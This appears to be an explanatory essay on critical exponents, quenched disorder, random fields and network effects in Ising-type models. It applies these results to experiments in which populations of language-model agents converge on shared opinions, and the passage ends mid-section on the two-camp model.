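# Quenched disorder, long-range interactions and finite size as limits on universality, and what they mean for populations of AI agents

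## What is a universality class, and what does it take for a system to belong to one?

A universality class is a family of systems that behave identically near a phase transition even though their parts have little in common. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (2024) notes that water at its critical point is in the same class as magnets whose atoms can point only up or down along one crystal axis. The critical point is the temperature and pressure at which liquid and vapour stop being different. Knowing the class is enough to predict how the water's density or the magnet's magnetization changes close to the transition, without any chemistry. Researchers have applied models of this kind to neuroscience and economics, according to *Reconstructing the Probability Measure of a Curie-Weiss Model* (2025), and more recently to AI agents, which are programs that query a language model and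 act on its answers.

### A magnet and its exponents

As a magnet is heated, its magnetization shrinks until it vanishes at a critical temperature T_c. This is a phase transition, a change in a system's collective state at a particular value of a control parameter, here the temperature. The standard model of this transition, the Ising model, places a spin, a variable equal to +1 or −1, on every site of a lattice. Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree, so low temperature favours agreement and thermal noise works against it. The average of all the spins, m, is the order parameter, which measures collective order. It is zero when the two values are equally common and ±1 when all the spins agree. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, separates first-order transitions, in which m jumps, from continuous ones, in which m falls to zero without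 a jump. Universality here concerns continuous transitions.

Just below T_c, m follows the power law m ∝ (T_c − T)^β, where β is a critical exponent. Vojta, in *Rare region effects at classical, quantum, and nonequilibrium phase transitions*, gives β = 1/8 for two-dimensional Ising magnets and about 0.32 for three-dimensional ones. Mean-field theory, in which each unit responds to the average of the whole population, gives 1/2 in every dimension. For the three-dimensional model, *3D Ising Model* (2020) reports the exponents ν = 0.629971 and η = 0.036298, which give β = 0.326 through the relation β = ν(1 + η)/2.

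The differences are large in practice. If the constant of proportionality were one, m at one per cent below T_c would be 0.56 in two dimensions, 0.22 in three and 0.10 in mean-field theory. Van der Waals knew that his mean-field theory of fluids gave a square root, while the measurements fitted a power near one third. Kadanoff recounts that hardly anyone pursued the discrepancy at the time because no theory produced any power other than one half.

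The correlation length ξ is roughly the distance over which the fluctuations of different spins are correlated. Near the transition it grows as ξ ∝ |T − T_c|^(−ν), where the exponent ν describes how fast it grows, and at T_c it is infinite. Vojta explains universality by this growth. Close to the critical point, the system in effect averages over very large volumes, so the microscopic details drop out.

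### Why zooming out erases most details

Renormalization turns this averaging into a calculation. On a square lattice, for example, one step replaces each two-by-two block of spins with a single spin that stands for its majority, then shrinks the lattice so that the blocks sit where single spins sat before. The result is again a lattice of coupled spins, but the couplings have new strengths and the correlation length, counted in lattice steps, has halved. The same step is then repeated. Near the critical point, each departure from perfect criticality changes by a factor b^y when the scale changes by a factor b. Departures with positive y grow and are called *relevant*, while those with negative y shrink and are called *irrelevant*.

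For the two-dimensional Ising model, *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026) lists only two relevant quantities: the distance from the critical temperature, with y = 1, and an external magnetic field, which favours one direction, with y = 15/8. Ten doublings of scale multiply a small temperature offset by about a thousand and a small field by about 440,000. Couplings between next-nearest neighbours and the difference between a square and a triangular lattice both die away, and how fast they do so matters for any finite experiment. Akritidis, Garcés and colleagues (2026), in *Fate of the Ising universality class under nonreciprocal interactions*, fit the leading leftover correction in their Ising-type model with a power of −4/3, so each doubling of the system leaves about 40 per cent of it. The textbook also warns that showing a detail is irrelevant takes a calculation, and that an intuition that it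 ought to average out is not enough, which is easy to forget outside physics.

The exponent 1/8 falls out of the two growth rates. Write t for the relative distance from T_c and d for the dimension. Zooming out by b turns t into b^(y_t) t, and the magnetization obeys

m(t) = b^(−(d − y_h)) m(b^(y_t) t).

If we choose b so that b^(y_t)|t| = 1, the last factor is constant and m ∝ |t|^β, with β = (d − y_h)/y_t = (2 − 15/8)/1 = 1/8. This formula doesn't depend on the strength of the coupling or the shape of the lattice, so very different materials can have the same exponent.

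Systems belong to the same universality class if, as we zoom out, their irrelevant details fade and they approach the same end point, called a *fixed point*. According to *Diversity of critical behavior within a universality class* (2008), members of a class share their critical exponents and, after two amplitudes are rescaled, the functions that connect order parameter, temperature and field near the transition. They do not share the critical temperature, which depends on all the details that don't affect the exponents.

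Very few details of a system still matter after zooming out. *Phase Transitions and Scaling in Systems Far From Equilibrium* (2016) lists the dimension of space, the number of components of the order parameter and, for long-range interactions, the power law by which they weaken with distance. The number of components reflects the system's symmetry. An Ising magnet has one component, and its energy stays the same if every spin flips. A Heisenberg magnet, whose spins can point in any direction in space, has three components, and its β in three dimensions is about 0.35.

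Dimension matters because fluctuations around the average weaken as the dimension rises. Above the *upper critical dimension*, which is four for these magnets, mean-field theory gives the right exponents because fluctuations no longer affect them. In one dimension, fluctuations are so strong that an Ising chain with short-range coupling does not order at any temperature above absolute zero.

All of this assumes that a system's units are alike, or alike enough for their differences to average out, that their influence on each other is short-range or falls off with distance in a known way, and that there are very many of them. Kadanoff derives the last condition from the sum over configurations, which determines every thermal property. In a finite system this sum has finitely many smooth terms, so no thermal property can change abruptly, and a small system shows only a rounded version of the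 transition. A population of a few dozen agents with different instructions, each reading all the others' messages, may violate all three assumptions.

### Differences that stay and differences that pass

Physicists call differences between units or links *quenched* when they stay fixed while the system evolves, and *annealed* when they are repeatedly redrawn. An impurity atom locked in a crystal is an example of quenched disorder. Annealed differences average out over time for each unit, but a unit that starts out unusual because of quenched disorder stays unusual.

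Two kinds of quenched disorder have very different consequences. *Random-strength disorder* varies how strongly units respond to or influence each other, but favours neither state. Vojta calls it random-T_c or random-mass disorder, and his example is a magnet in which nonmagnetic atoms replace some of the magnetic ones. Flipping every spin in such a magnet leaves its energy unchanged. A *random field* gives each unit its own bias toward one state. The biases may cancel across the population, but flipping every spin now changes the energy, so the disorder breaks the symmetry between the two states at every site.

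Renormalization applies to disorder as it does to any other detail. *Critical points and quenched disorder* (Vojta and Sknepnek, 2004) describes three outcomes for differences in strength as the scale grows: they shrink until the system looks uniform, they settle at a fixed relative size and bring new exponents, or they grow without limit. The Harris criterion, an inequality on ν, determines whether weak disorder of this sort can leave the original exponents unchanged.

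### The fully connected model

The simplest model with a transition links every unit to every other. It goes by the name of Curie and Weiss, and a few lines suffice to solve it. Start with a single unit under a bias h, measured against the noise. It takes the values +1 and −1 with probabilities in the ratio e^h to e^(−h), so its average is tanh h. Now let each of the N units act on each other one with strength K/N. Together the others add Km to the bias, and the average must reproduce itself:

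m = tanh(Km + h).

On a lattice, replacing a unit's neighbours with their average is only an approximation, because the average of a few neighbours fluctuates too much. Kadanoff calls the equation "entirely wrong" for one-dimensional systems, where it predicts order. On a complete graph, where every unit is linked to every other, the average runs over N − 1 units, and the equation becomes exact as N grows. But because the equation does not include N, it wrongly predicts a sharp threshold at any size.

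When h = 0, the threshold for order is K = 1. The curve tanh(Km) leaves the origin with slope K and then flattens. If K is at most 1, it meets the straight line m only at zero, and the population stays evenly split. If K exceeds 1, the curve starts out above the line and crosses it at some positive m, with a mirror image at −m. The solution m = 0 still exists but is unstable, because a small excess m produces a response of about Km, which is larger than m.

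For the behaviour nearby, invert the equation to artanh m = Km + h and expand the left side as m + m³/3 + …. Dropping the higher terms leaves

m³/3 = (K − 1)m + h.

Without bias, the cubic gives m = ±√(3(K − 1)), which has the mean-field exponent 1/2. It is accurate only near the threshold; at K = 1.1 it gives m = 0.55, while the full equation gives 0.50. A slight common preference has a much larger effect at the threshold than well below it. A bias of 0.01 moves m to about 0.02 at K = 0.5, where m ≈ h/(1 − K), but to about 0.3 at K = 1, where the linear term vanishes and m becomes (3h)^(1/3). Above the threshold, a majority opposed to the bias can persist while |h| is below (2/3)(K − 1)^(3/2). At that value the opposed state merges with the unstable one, at m² = K − 1, and disappears.

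### From spins to agents

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found this equation in groups of language-model agents. At each step they picked one agent at random, gave it a list of all the others' opinions, and asked which of two opinions it supported. The agents had no memory. For almost every combination of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion followed ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}. Their β is the coupling written as K above, not the exponent β, and the bias written as h above equals their βh.

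| In the magnet | In a group of agents |
|---|---|
| Spin, +1 or −1 | The opinion an agent currently holds |
| Order parameter m | Share holding one opinion minus share holding the other |
| Coupling K | Conformity: how strongly an agent follows the others |
| Field or bias h | The model's own preference for one opinion or label |
| Thermal noise | Randomness in the model's answers |

In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026), the agents instead sit on a square lattice and receive only the states of their four nearest neighbours. De Nobili fits the same kind of curve, with a coupling J per neighbour. With four neighbours, K = 4J, so the mean-field threshold would be J = 0.25, but the exact Ising threshold on this lattice is J ≈ 0.44. A threshold measured in one arrangement of agents therefore does not carry over to another, even when individual agents respond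 in the same way.

The analogy in the last row of the table is the loosest. In a magnet, raising the temperature weakens K and h by the same factor. Language models also have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they pick each word. De Marzo and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 0.5 for two models and found hardly any change in the response curve. De Nobili scanned a far wider range, from 0.05 to about 3.2, and found that coupling and bias both fall as the setting rises, at rates that differ from model to model. The setting is therefore a poor measure of temperature in the magnet's sense, and K and h have to be estimated from the measured responses. Some of the noise may also come from the prompt. De Marzo and colleagues gave the agents new random names and reshuffled the list at every step. These differences are annealed, and they could vary the answers even if the model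 always picked its most likely word. A role or memory that an agent kept throughout would be quenched.

A more basic difference is that an Ising magnet has a single energy function and its dynamics satisfy *detailed balance*, meaning that in the steady state every change of configuration happens as often as its reverse. Agents need not have either property. De Nobili lists three conditions for the two-dimensional Ising class (symmetry between the states, detailed balance and short-range interactions) and argues that language models generally break the first two. An agent's answer may also depend on the order or wording in which its neighbours' states appear, not only on their sum. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, report some evidence that agents can satisfy detailed balance. In a formula-fitting task, the ratios of forward to backward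 transitions between an agent's outputs had a correlation of 0.92 with the ratios detailed balance predicts. But they followed the successive outputs of a single agent, so the result is weak evidence about a group whose members influence one another.

The worry mostly disappears for fully connected groups. Suppose identical agents without memory answer one at a time, and each answer depends only on the number n of other agents holding opinion A. The answering agent then chooses A with probability P(n) and B with probability 1 − P(n). If each configuration with n + 1 supporters of A has P(n)/[1 − P(n)] times the weight of a configuration with n, every move balances its reverse, whatever the shape of P. This condition is called detailed balance. *Exact solution of the isotropic majority-vote model on complete graphs* (Fronczak and Fronczak, 2016) works out one such case, in which each unit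 adopts the majority view around it, except for a fixed rate of error. The model violates detailed balance on a square lattice but satisfies it on a complete graph, where it has an explicit energy function.

On lattices, models that violate detailed balance often stay in the same universality class as models that obey it. The square-lattice majority-vote model violates it but has the exponents of the two-dimensional Ising model. This agrees with a 1985 argument by Grinstein and colleagues, reported in *Universality classes in nonequilibrium lattice systems*, that two-state models with short-range rules and symmetry between the states should fall in the Ising class with or without detailed balance. The voter model, in which a unit copies a randomly chosen neighbour, is a known exception. Akritidis and colleagues ran a harder test, using spins that respond more strongly to neighbours on one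 side than on the other, so that influence is not mutual and no global energy exists. The ratio β/ν was 0.1251, against the Ising value of 0.125, although the critical temperature rose from 2.27 to 9.15 at the strongest asymmetry. Some ratios that physicists use to identify a class in finite systems also shifted, which makes them unreliable for agents whose influence is one-sided.

Broken symmetry is the more serious of De Nobili's two violations. A shared preference for one label acts as a field, which is the fastest-growing relevant quantity in the Ising model. Any nonzero field replaces the continuous transition with a gradual crossover.

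One-sided influence can still change the class when it has a particular structure. Garcia Lorenzana, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbative criteria for the relevance of nonreciprocity on phase transitions*, considered two identical populations, A and B, where A tends to align with B and B tends to oppose A. If nothing else couples them, even a weak effect of this kind is relevant. *Nonreciprocal Ising model* (2023) found in three-dimensional simulations that the exponents then change from Ising values to those of the XY class, whose order parameter has two components. The ordered state also oscillates instead of settling. If the two populations also attract each other, a weak asymmetry leaves the Ising exponents unchanged.

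## When do differences in how strongly units respond change the critical behaviour?

In 1974 A. B. Harris found that the impurities in a crystal can average out, leaving its transition sharp, and worked out the condition on the pure material's ν under which they do. Physicists had previously suspected that impurities destroy every sharp transition, because different parts of an impure crystal would order at different temperatures.

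### The Harris criterion

Suppose impurities raise or lower the transition temperature slightly at each site, independently of the other sites, and let t be the distance of the whole system from its transition. Vojta derives the criterion by dividing the system into blocks one correlation length ξ across. The spins in a block fluctuate together, so the block behaves as if it had a single transition temperature, the average of the local values over its ξ^d sites. Averages of n independent numbers differ from one another by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The spread between blocks is therefore

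Δ ∝ ξ^(−d/2) ∝ t^(dν/2),

because ξ ∝ t^(−ν). A sharp transition with the old exponents requires Δ to be smaller than t. If it were larger, some blocks would already be past their own transitions while others were still short of theirs. Dividing one by the other gives

Δ/t ∝ t^(dν/2 − 1).

As t approaches zero, this ratio vanishes if dν > 2 and grows if dν < 2. The inequality dν > 2 is the Harris criterion. Physicists often state it in terms of the specific heat, which varies as t^(−α) near the transition. Since α = 2 − dν, a pure system satisfies the criterion when α is negative.

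In three dimensions, the Heisenberg magnet satisfies dν > 2, with ν ≈ 0.698 and dν ≈ 2.09, but the Ising magnet does not, with ν ≈ 0.630 and dν ≈ 1.89. In simulations, randomly removing spins from the Ising magnet changes ν to about 0.684. Kazmin and Janke (2020), in *Critical exponent ν of the Ising model in three dimensions*, fitted a common exponent to eight concentrations of empty sites, from 5 to 40 per cent, and obtained 0.688. Diluted Ising magnets thus form their own universality class, and the amount of dilution does not affect their critical behaviour.

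Both margins are small, so the effect is hard to see. As the distance from the transition shrinks from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the ratio Δ/t falls by only a fifth in the Heisenberg magnet and rises by only 29 per cent in the Ising magnet. Weak disorder can therefore leave the exponents looking like those of the pure system over any range an experiment covers. In *Temperature scaling analysis of the 3D disordered Ising model*, Kazmin and Janke (2023) still found their exponent estimates drifting from the pure value toward the diluted one at 10 per cent dilution, on lattices 256 sites wide.

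The two-dimensional Ising model has ν = 1, so dν is exactly 2 and the Harris criterion is inconclusive. De Nobili's agents on a square lattice would belong to this class if they met its conditions, so the criterion alone does not determine whether differences in how strongly they respond would change their critical exponents.

Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for the old exponents to survive. The derivation assumes weak disorder and uses only its average over large blocks. Strong disorder can produce new behaviour at some finite scale, and the average does not capture rare regions, which are unusually favourable to order.

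### What happens to disorder on larger scales

In a diluted Heisenberg magnet, which passes the criterion, the disorder weakens under renormalization and the exponents stay the same as in the pure magnet. In the diluted Ising magnet, the relative strength of the disorder grows at first and then settles at a finite value, and the transition still follows power laws but with new exponents. The new ν is about 0.684, so in three dimensions dν is about 2.05, which satisfies the inequality that the pure ν violated. The new ν must satisfy it, because Chayes and colleagues proved in 1986 that dν ≥ 2 at the transition of a disordered system, where ν is the disordered system's own exponent.

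Disorder can also grow without limit, at what physicists call an infinite-randomness critical point. The best understood example is a chain of quantum spins at absolute zero, which Daniel Fisher solved in the 1990s. Neighbouring spins have random couplings J, and a random transverse field h makes each spin flip between its two states, so quantum fluctuations disrupt the magnetic order as heat does in an ordinary magnet. Fisher's method repeatedly removes the strongest remaining term in the chain. If that term is a coupling J, the two spins it joins merge into one, with a new field h₁h₂/J. If it is a field h, that spin drops out and its neighbours acquire a coupling J₁J₂/h. In both cases the new term is weaker than every term it replaces. After many steps the remaining strengths differ by many orders of magnitude.

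At an ordinary critical point, the relaxation time τ grows as a power of the correlation length, ξ^z, but at an infinite-randomness point its logarithm does, ln τ ∝ ξ^ψ, with ψ = 1/2 in Fisher's chain. This much faster growth is called *activated scaling*. With all constants set to one and z = 2, raising ξ from 100 to 10,000 increases the relaxation time from 10⁴ to 10⁸ steps under ordinary scaling, and from about 2 × 10⁴ to about 3 × 10⁴³ under activated scaling. Most known examples are quantum systems, in which fixed impurities act as disorder perfectly correlated along the time direction. Vojta also lists a classical example, the one-dimensional contact process, in which activity spreads between neighbours and dies out at random.

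### When a larger sample is no more typical

A sample here is one arrangement of the fixed differences, such as one diluted crystal. For a quantity measured in many samples of width L, the relative spread R is its variance across samples divided by its squared mean. The quantity is *self-averaging* if R vanishes as L grows, so one very large sample can represent all of them.

Far from a transition, a large sample contains many independent blocks, and R falls in proportion to 1/L^d. At the transition, the correlation length exceeds the sample size, so the sample behaves like a single block. Aharony and Harris (1996) calculated in *Absence of Self-Averaging and Universal Fluctuations in Random Systems Near Critical Points* that R still falls there if the pure system satisfies the Harris criterion, but only as L^(α/ν). For the Heisenberg magnet, R falls by about a quarter when the number of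 spins increases a thousandfold. They also found that R approaches a constant if the pure system does not satisfy the criterion and the disorder settles at a finite strength. The distribution across samples then keeps the same non-Gaussian shape at every large size, and this shape is universal.

Wiseman and Domany (1995), in *Lack of Self-Averaging in Critical Disordered Systems*, had already found that magnetization and susceptibility did not self-average in a two-dimensional model. Their theory, however, implied that R should eventually decline as L^(α/ν) in every case. They tested this on the three-dimensional Ising model with a fifth of the sites empty, using between 1,479 and 32,000 samples at each size. *Lack of Self Averaging and Finite Size Scaling in Critical Disordered Systems* (Wiseman and Domany, 1998) reports that R for the susceptibility levelled off, which contradicted their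 prediction and agreed with Aharony and Harris's.

Most of the spread arises because each sample has its own apparent transition temperature. The standard deviation of this temperature across samples was about 2.13 L^(−1/ν), four times the shift of its average from the infinite-size value. The standard deviation is 0.14 per cent of T_c at L = 64 and, if the formula still holds, about 8 per cent at L = 4, a lattice of 64 sites. When Wiseman and Domany measured each sample at its own susceptibility peak instead of at the common T_c, the distribution became about 70 times narrower, but the remaining spread did not shrink with size.

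When agents have permanent roles, each set of roles counts as one sample. Running the same set a hundred times averages out the noise in the answers, but not the differences between one set of roles and another. Close to a transition, an experimenter needs to run many different sets.

### Disorder that extends over long distances

The derivation of dν > 2 treats the sites as independent, but defects in real materials often form lines or clumps, and similar agents may sit near one another in a network. If the correlation between defects falls with distance r as r^(−a), with a smaller than d, the variance of a block average falls only as ξ^(−a). The condition then becomes aν > 2, which Weinrib and Halperin derived in 1983. *Short-time critical dynamics of the three-dimensional systems with long-range correlated disorder* (2007) states that the ordinary criterion still applies when a is at least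 d. The Heisenberg magnet narrowly satisfies the ordinary criterion when defects are independent, but violates the new condition once a drops below 2.87.

Weinrib and Halperin also predicted the exponent of the resulting class, ν = 2/a, but the evidence for this is much less consistent. In the finite-size results that Kazmin and Janke compiled in 2023, ν rises as a falls, roughly in proportion to 1/a, but lies 5 to 9 per cent above the prediction for a between 1.5 and 3. For a = 2, where the prediction is 1, they list earlier results from 0.71 to 1.01. In *Three-dimensional universality class of Ising model with power-law-correlated critical disorder* (2019), Wang, Meier and colleagues used snapshots of a pure Ising model at its critical point as the pattern of strong and weak bonds. Such a pattern has a ≈ 1.04, so the formula gives ν ≈ 1.9, but they measured 1.13. Researchers broadly agree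 that slowly decaying correlations create a new class, but not on its exponents. The original derivation expands around four dimensions with a also close to 4, and it may not hold in three dimensions with a = 2.

Long-range interactions can stop disorder from changing the critical exponents. Shapoval and Dudka (2025), in *Critical exponents of the Ising model with quenched structural disorder*, studied diluted Ising magnets whose coupling falls with distance x as x^(−(d+σ)). For σ ≤ d/2, mean-field exponents apply and dilution no longer changes them. For intermediate σ, dilution and long-range coupling together produce yet another universality class, though no simulations had tested their estimates of its exponent ν. The fully connected model is a more extreme case than any of these, because its coupling doesn't depend on distance.

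### Unequal units on a complete graph

On a complete graph there are no blocks to compare, but we can calculate the effect of unequal units directly. Let unit i respond to the average opinion with its own coupling K_i. Without bias, the self-consistency equation becomes

m = ⟨tanh(K_i m)⟩,

where the brackets denote an average over units. For small m this expands to

m = ⟨K⟩m − ⟨K³⟩m³/3 + …,

which gives m² ≈ 3(⟨K⟩ − 1)/⟨K³⟩. The threshold is at ⟨K⟩ = 1, and the exponent remains 1/2 as long as ⟨K³⟩ is finite and positive. Only the prefactor depends on how the couplings vary.

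That prefactor can change m considerably. If half the units have K = 0.2 and half have K = 2, the average is 1.1 and the full equation gives m = 0.29, compared with 0.50 for identical units with K = 1.1. The responsive half has an average opinion of 0.53 and the unresponsive half 0.06, so the order is shared very unevenly. Contrarians, which have negative K, can also change the kind of transition. A few strong ones can make ⟨K³⟩ negative while ⟨K⟩ is still near 1, and m then jumps at the transition instead of rising continuously from zero.

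The differences also matter in finite groups. If we draw N units at random, ⟨K⟩ varies from group to group by an amount proportional to 1/√N. Finite size blurs the fully connected transition over a range of K that also shrinks as 1/√N, so the variation between groups never becomes negligible compared with the blurring. In the example above, about a quarter of randomly drawn groups of 50 would have an average K below 1, even though the population they come from is above the threshold. An experimenter who draws only one group can therefore get the exponent right but the threshold wrong.

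Units may also differ in influence. If unit i has weight w_i in the average that all units respond to, the threshold becomes ⟨wK⟩/⟨w⟩ = 1. Weights that are independent of K cancel out. If the more influential units are also more responsive, the group orders at a lower average K.

### Heavy tails and hubs

The exponent changes when very large couplings are common enough to make ⟨K³⟩ infinite. Units with K above roughly 1/m already follow the majority almost completely, so the cubic expansion fails for them. If the share of units with coupling K falls as K^(−γ), with γ between 2 and 4, averaging tanh(K_i m) over the whole tail replaces the m³ term with one proportional to m^(γ−1), which gives m ∝ (⟨K⟩ − 1)^(1/(γ−2)). For γ = 3, the order parameter grows linearly with the distance above the threshold instead of as its square root.

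The best-known examples of this effect are networks in which a few hubs have very many links. A unit with k neighbours receives k influences and exerts k, so its degree k is both its coupling and its weight. In mean-field theory the threshold temperature is T_c = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, in units of the strength of one link. This weighting adds a factor of k, so the exponent 1/2 requires a finite fourth moment, ⟨k⁴⟩, instead of a finite third moment.

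Leone, Vázquez and colleagues, in *Ferromagnetic ordering in graphs with arbitrary degree distribution*, and Dorogovtsev, Goltsev and Mendes, in *Ising Model on Networks with an Arbitrary Distribution of Connections*, worked this out independently in 2002. Both groups also found the exact threshold, tanh(1/T_c) = ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩), where k is the number of links a unit has. If every unit has four neighbours, this gives T_c = 2.89, whereas mean-field theory gives 4. The share of units with k links is proportional to k^(−γ), and the exponents depend on γ. In the table, τ = 1 − T/T_c.

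| Tail exponent γ | Order parameter just below T_c | Threshold in a network of N units |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | τ^(1/2) | Finite |
| 5 | τ^(1/2), with a logarithmic correction | Finite |
| Between 3 and 5 | τ^(1/(γ−3)) | Finite |
| 3 | No finite T_c in an infinite network | Grows as ln N |
| Between 2 and 3 | No finite T_c in an infinite network | Grows as N^((3−γ)/(γ−1)) |

For γ of 3 or less, hubs keep a large enough network ordered at any given temperature, so the threshold depends on the network's size, N. At γ = 3 with an average of ten links per unit, Dorogovtsev and colleagues predict T_c ≈ 2.5 ln N. An earlier simulation of a growing network had given 2.6 ln N − 3, which is close, considering that the theory leaves out the correlations between degrees in such a network. *Ising critical exponents on random trees and graphs* (2012) later proved several of the exponents rigorously.

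Hubs have this effect even when their partners keep changing. *Critical behavior of the Ising model in annealed scale-free networks* (2009) maps a network whose links are constantly redrawn onto a fully connected model with unequal couplings. The main exponents are the same as those of a network with permanent links. The effect depends on some units permanently having far more influence than others.

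In practice every network has a largest hub, so all moments of its degree distribution are finite. Leone and colleagues show that the magnetization exponent is then 1/2 in a narrow window near T_c, whatever the value of γ, and 1/(γ − 3) outside it. The window shrinks toward zero as the largest hub grows. With γ = 4 and 1,000 units, the largest degree is only about ten times the smallest, so there is little range over which either power law could appear clearly. An exponent fitted to data from such a network may depend as much on the range of the fit as on the system's universality class.

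Weakening the links of hubs can undo the hubs' effect on critical behaviour. *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) reviews work by Giuraniuc and colleagues, who made the coupling between units with degrees k_i and k_j proportional to (k_i k_j)^(−μ). The model then behaves like one with equal couplings and a degree distribution whose tail exponent is γ′ = (γ − μ)/(1 − μ) instead of γ. For γ = 3, μ = 1/2 gives γ′ = 5, which restores a finite threshold and, apart from a logarithmic correction, the mean-field exponent.

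## What happens when units differ in what they prefer?

Differences in preference can destroy an ordered state that differences in interaction strength would leave intact. In a magnet whose interactions vary only in strength, flipping every spin in a region changes the energy only at the region's surface, because each pair of neighbours inside still agrees or disagrees as before. A random field biases each spin toward one direction, so flipping the region also changes the energy inside it. These biases rarely cancel exactly, so some regions lower their energy by pointing against the majority. Fixed personas or instructions that incline each AI agent toward one of two answers act as a random field.

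### The price of a domain wall

In 1975 Imry and Ma worked out when such regions would break up an ordered magnet. *Phases and phase transitions in disordered quantum systems* (2013) goes through their argument. Start with every spin up and turn over a block of side L in d dimensions. Each pair of neighbours across the surface now disagrees, so this *domain wall* costs an energy proportional to JL^(d−1), where J is the coupling between neighbours. Inside the block, L^d independent biases of spread σ add up to a total of order σL^(d/2). In about half of all places the total favours down, and turning the block over gains that much energy. The ratio of gain to cost is therefore

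gain/cost ∝ (σ/J) L^(1−d/2).

In three dimensions, the ratio of field energy to wall energy falls as 1/√L. Weak fields can flip a few small clusters, but flipping a large domain would raise the total energy, so the order survives. In one dimension the ratio grows as √L, so flipping a long enough domain lowers the total energy. A domain in a chain has two walls, which together add 4J, while aligning with the fields typically lowers the energy by 2σ√L. The two are equal at L = (2J/σ)², so fields a tenth as strong as the coupling break the chain into domains of roughly 400 spins, even without noise.

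Two dimensions are the marginal case, because the energy a domain gains from the fields and the energy its wall adds both grow in proportion to L. If the fields are weak, a typical square block gains less than its wall adds. But a wall can bend to enclose sites whose fields favour the flip. According to *Long range order for random field Ising and Potts models* (Ding and Zhuang, 2021), the best-shaped domain's gain per unit of wall stays bounded in three dimensions, but in two it grows slowly with the domain's size and eventually exceeds any fixed wall energy per unit length.

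Random fields destroy order more easily when spins can point in any direction. Such spins can turn gradually across the whole width of a domain, which lowers the energy of the wall to L^(d−2) and raises the marginal dimension from two to four. The three-dimensional Heisenberg magnet therefore loses its order in an arbitrarily weak random field that favours no direction on average, even though it keeps its exponents under weak random-strength disorder.

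Clustering also makes the units' biases more disruptive to order. If the correlation between biases falls with distance r as r^(−a), with a below d, the total bias in a block of side L grows as L^(d−a/2), and order survives only if a is greater than 2.

### What is proved

Imry and Ma's argument compares two estimates, and for years a calculation from perturbation theory contradicted it. The calculation gave the random-field magnet in d dimensions the same exponents as the pure magnet in d − 2. Since the pure Ising magnet needs more than one dimension to order, this implied that the random-field Ising magnet needs more than three. Imbrie proved in 1985 that it orders in three dimensions at zero temperature, and Bricmont and Kupiainen proved the same at low temperature in 1988. *Long range order for three-dimensional random field Ising model* (2022) extends this to every temperature below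 the pure magnet's T_c, provided the field is weak enough for that temperature.

Aizenman and Wehr (1990) proved in *Rounding Effects of Quenched Randomness on First-Order Phase Transitions* that, in two dimensions, independent random fields of any strength eliminate the ordered state at every temperature. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that an up state and a down state both exist. The difference between their free energies in a square of side L then depends on all L² local fields, and it varies from one arrangement of fields to another like a Gaussian variable with a standard deviation proportional to L. But with short-range coupling, this difference cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the length of the square's boundary, which is also proportional to L. A Gaussian variable is unbounded and would sometimes exceed this limit, so the two states cannot both exist.

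The theorem applies to whichever quantity the disorder acts on directly. Random fields act on the magnetization, so in two dimensions they remove its jump, and with it the order. Random strengths act on the energy, so in Potts models, whose units have more than two states, they remove the jump in energy at the transition, but an ordered state remains.

Results for an infinite lattice may not apply to a small one. According to Ding and Zhuang, the distance over which a two-dimensional magnet at low temperature still looks ordered scales roughly as exp(ε^(−4/3)), where ε is the spread of the fields relative to the coupling. If the constant in the exponent were one, the distance would be about 5,000 sites for ε = 0.2 and two billion for ε = 0.1. Agents on a small square lattice could therefore agree almost completely despite fixed differences in preference.

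Longer-range coupling protects order because units in a reversed region then disagree with units far beyond its surface. *Random field Ising model* (2011) repeats the estimate for couplings that weaken with distance r as r^(−α), and finds that order survives weak fields if α is below 3d/2. Aizenman and Wehr's theorem applies only when α is above that same value.

### Order on a complete graph

On a complete graph no region has a surface, and the outcome depends only on how the preferences are distributed. Leave out the noise at first. Unit i has a fixed preference f_i and adopts the sign of Jm + f_i, where J is now its total coupling to the rest of the population. Units with f_i above −Jm choose +1 and the others −1. If the preferences have a symmetric density ρ(f), then

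m = 2∫₀^(Jm) ρ(f) df.

For small m the right side is 2Jρ(0)m, so an even split is unstable when 2Jρ(0) exceeds 1. What matters is the density of nearly undecided units, since only they follow a slight majority. Gaussian preferences of spread σ have ρ(0) = 1/(σ√(2π)), which puts the threshold at

σ = √(2/π) J ≈ 0.80 J.

Below this spread, the population orders even though each unit has its own preference. At σ = 0.7J the equation gives m = 0.64, so 82 per cent of the units hold the majority opinion. Just below the threshold, m grows as the square root of the distance from it, which is the usual mean-field exponent of 1/2.

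The next term in the expansion shows why the exponent isn't always 1/2:

m = 2Jρ(0)m + J³ρ″(0)m³/3 + ….

If the density peaks at zero, ρ″(0) is negative and the cubic term limits the growth of m, so m rises continuously from zero. If the density has a dip at zero, the cubic term is positive, so a small majority gains units faster and faster as it grows, and m jumps. Aharony found in *Tricritical points in systems with random fields* (1978) that a symmetric distribution with a minimum at zero makes the transition abrupt if the transition temperature is low enough.

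Temperature matters because a noisy population is equivalent to a noise-free one whose preferences are more spread out. A unit that responds as tanh(Km + h) behaves exactly as if it drew a random number x with density ½sech²x before each decision, added it to Km + h and took the sign. Enough noise therefore fills in any dip in the distribution of preferences. A Gaussian distribution has no dip, and Dotsenko (2007) notes in *On the nature of the phase transition* that its transition on a complete graph is continuous at every noise level.

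### Two opposed camps

The simplest distribution with a dip has two equal camps with biases +h and −h. With noise included again, so that K and h replace J and f, the average opinion satisfies

m = ½[tanh(Km + h) + tanh(Km − h)].

An even split, in which each camp leans its own way, is always a solution. Expanding around it gives

m = K sech²h · m + (K³/3) sech²h (3 tanh²h − 1) m³ + ….

The split becomes unstable when K sech²h = 1. The threshold is the usual K = 1 without bias and rises to K = 1.09 at h = 0.3. The cubic term changes sign at tanh²h = 1/3, where sech²h = 2/3 and therefore K = 3/2. The transition changes from continuous to abrupt at this *tricritical point*, where h ≈ 0.66, or about 0.44 times the coupling.

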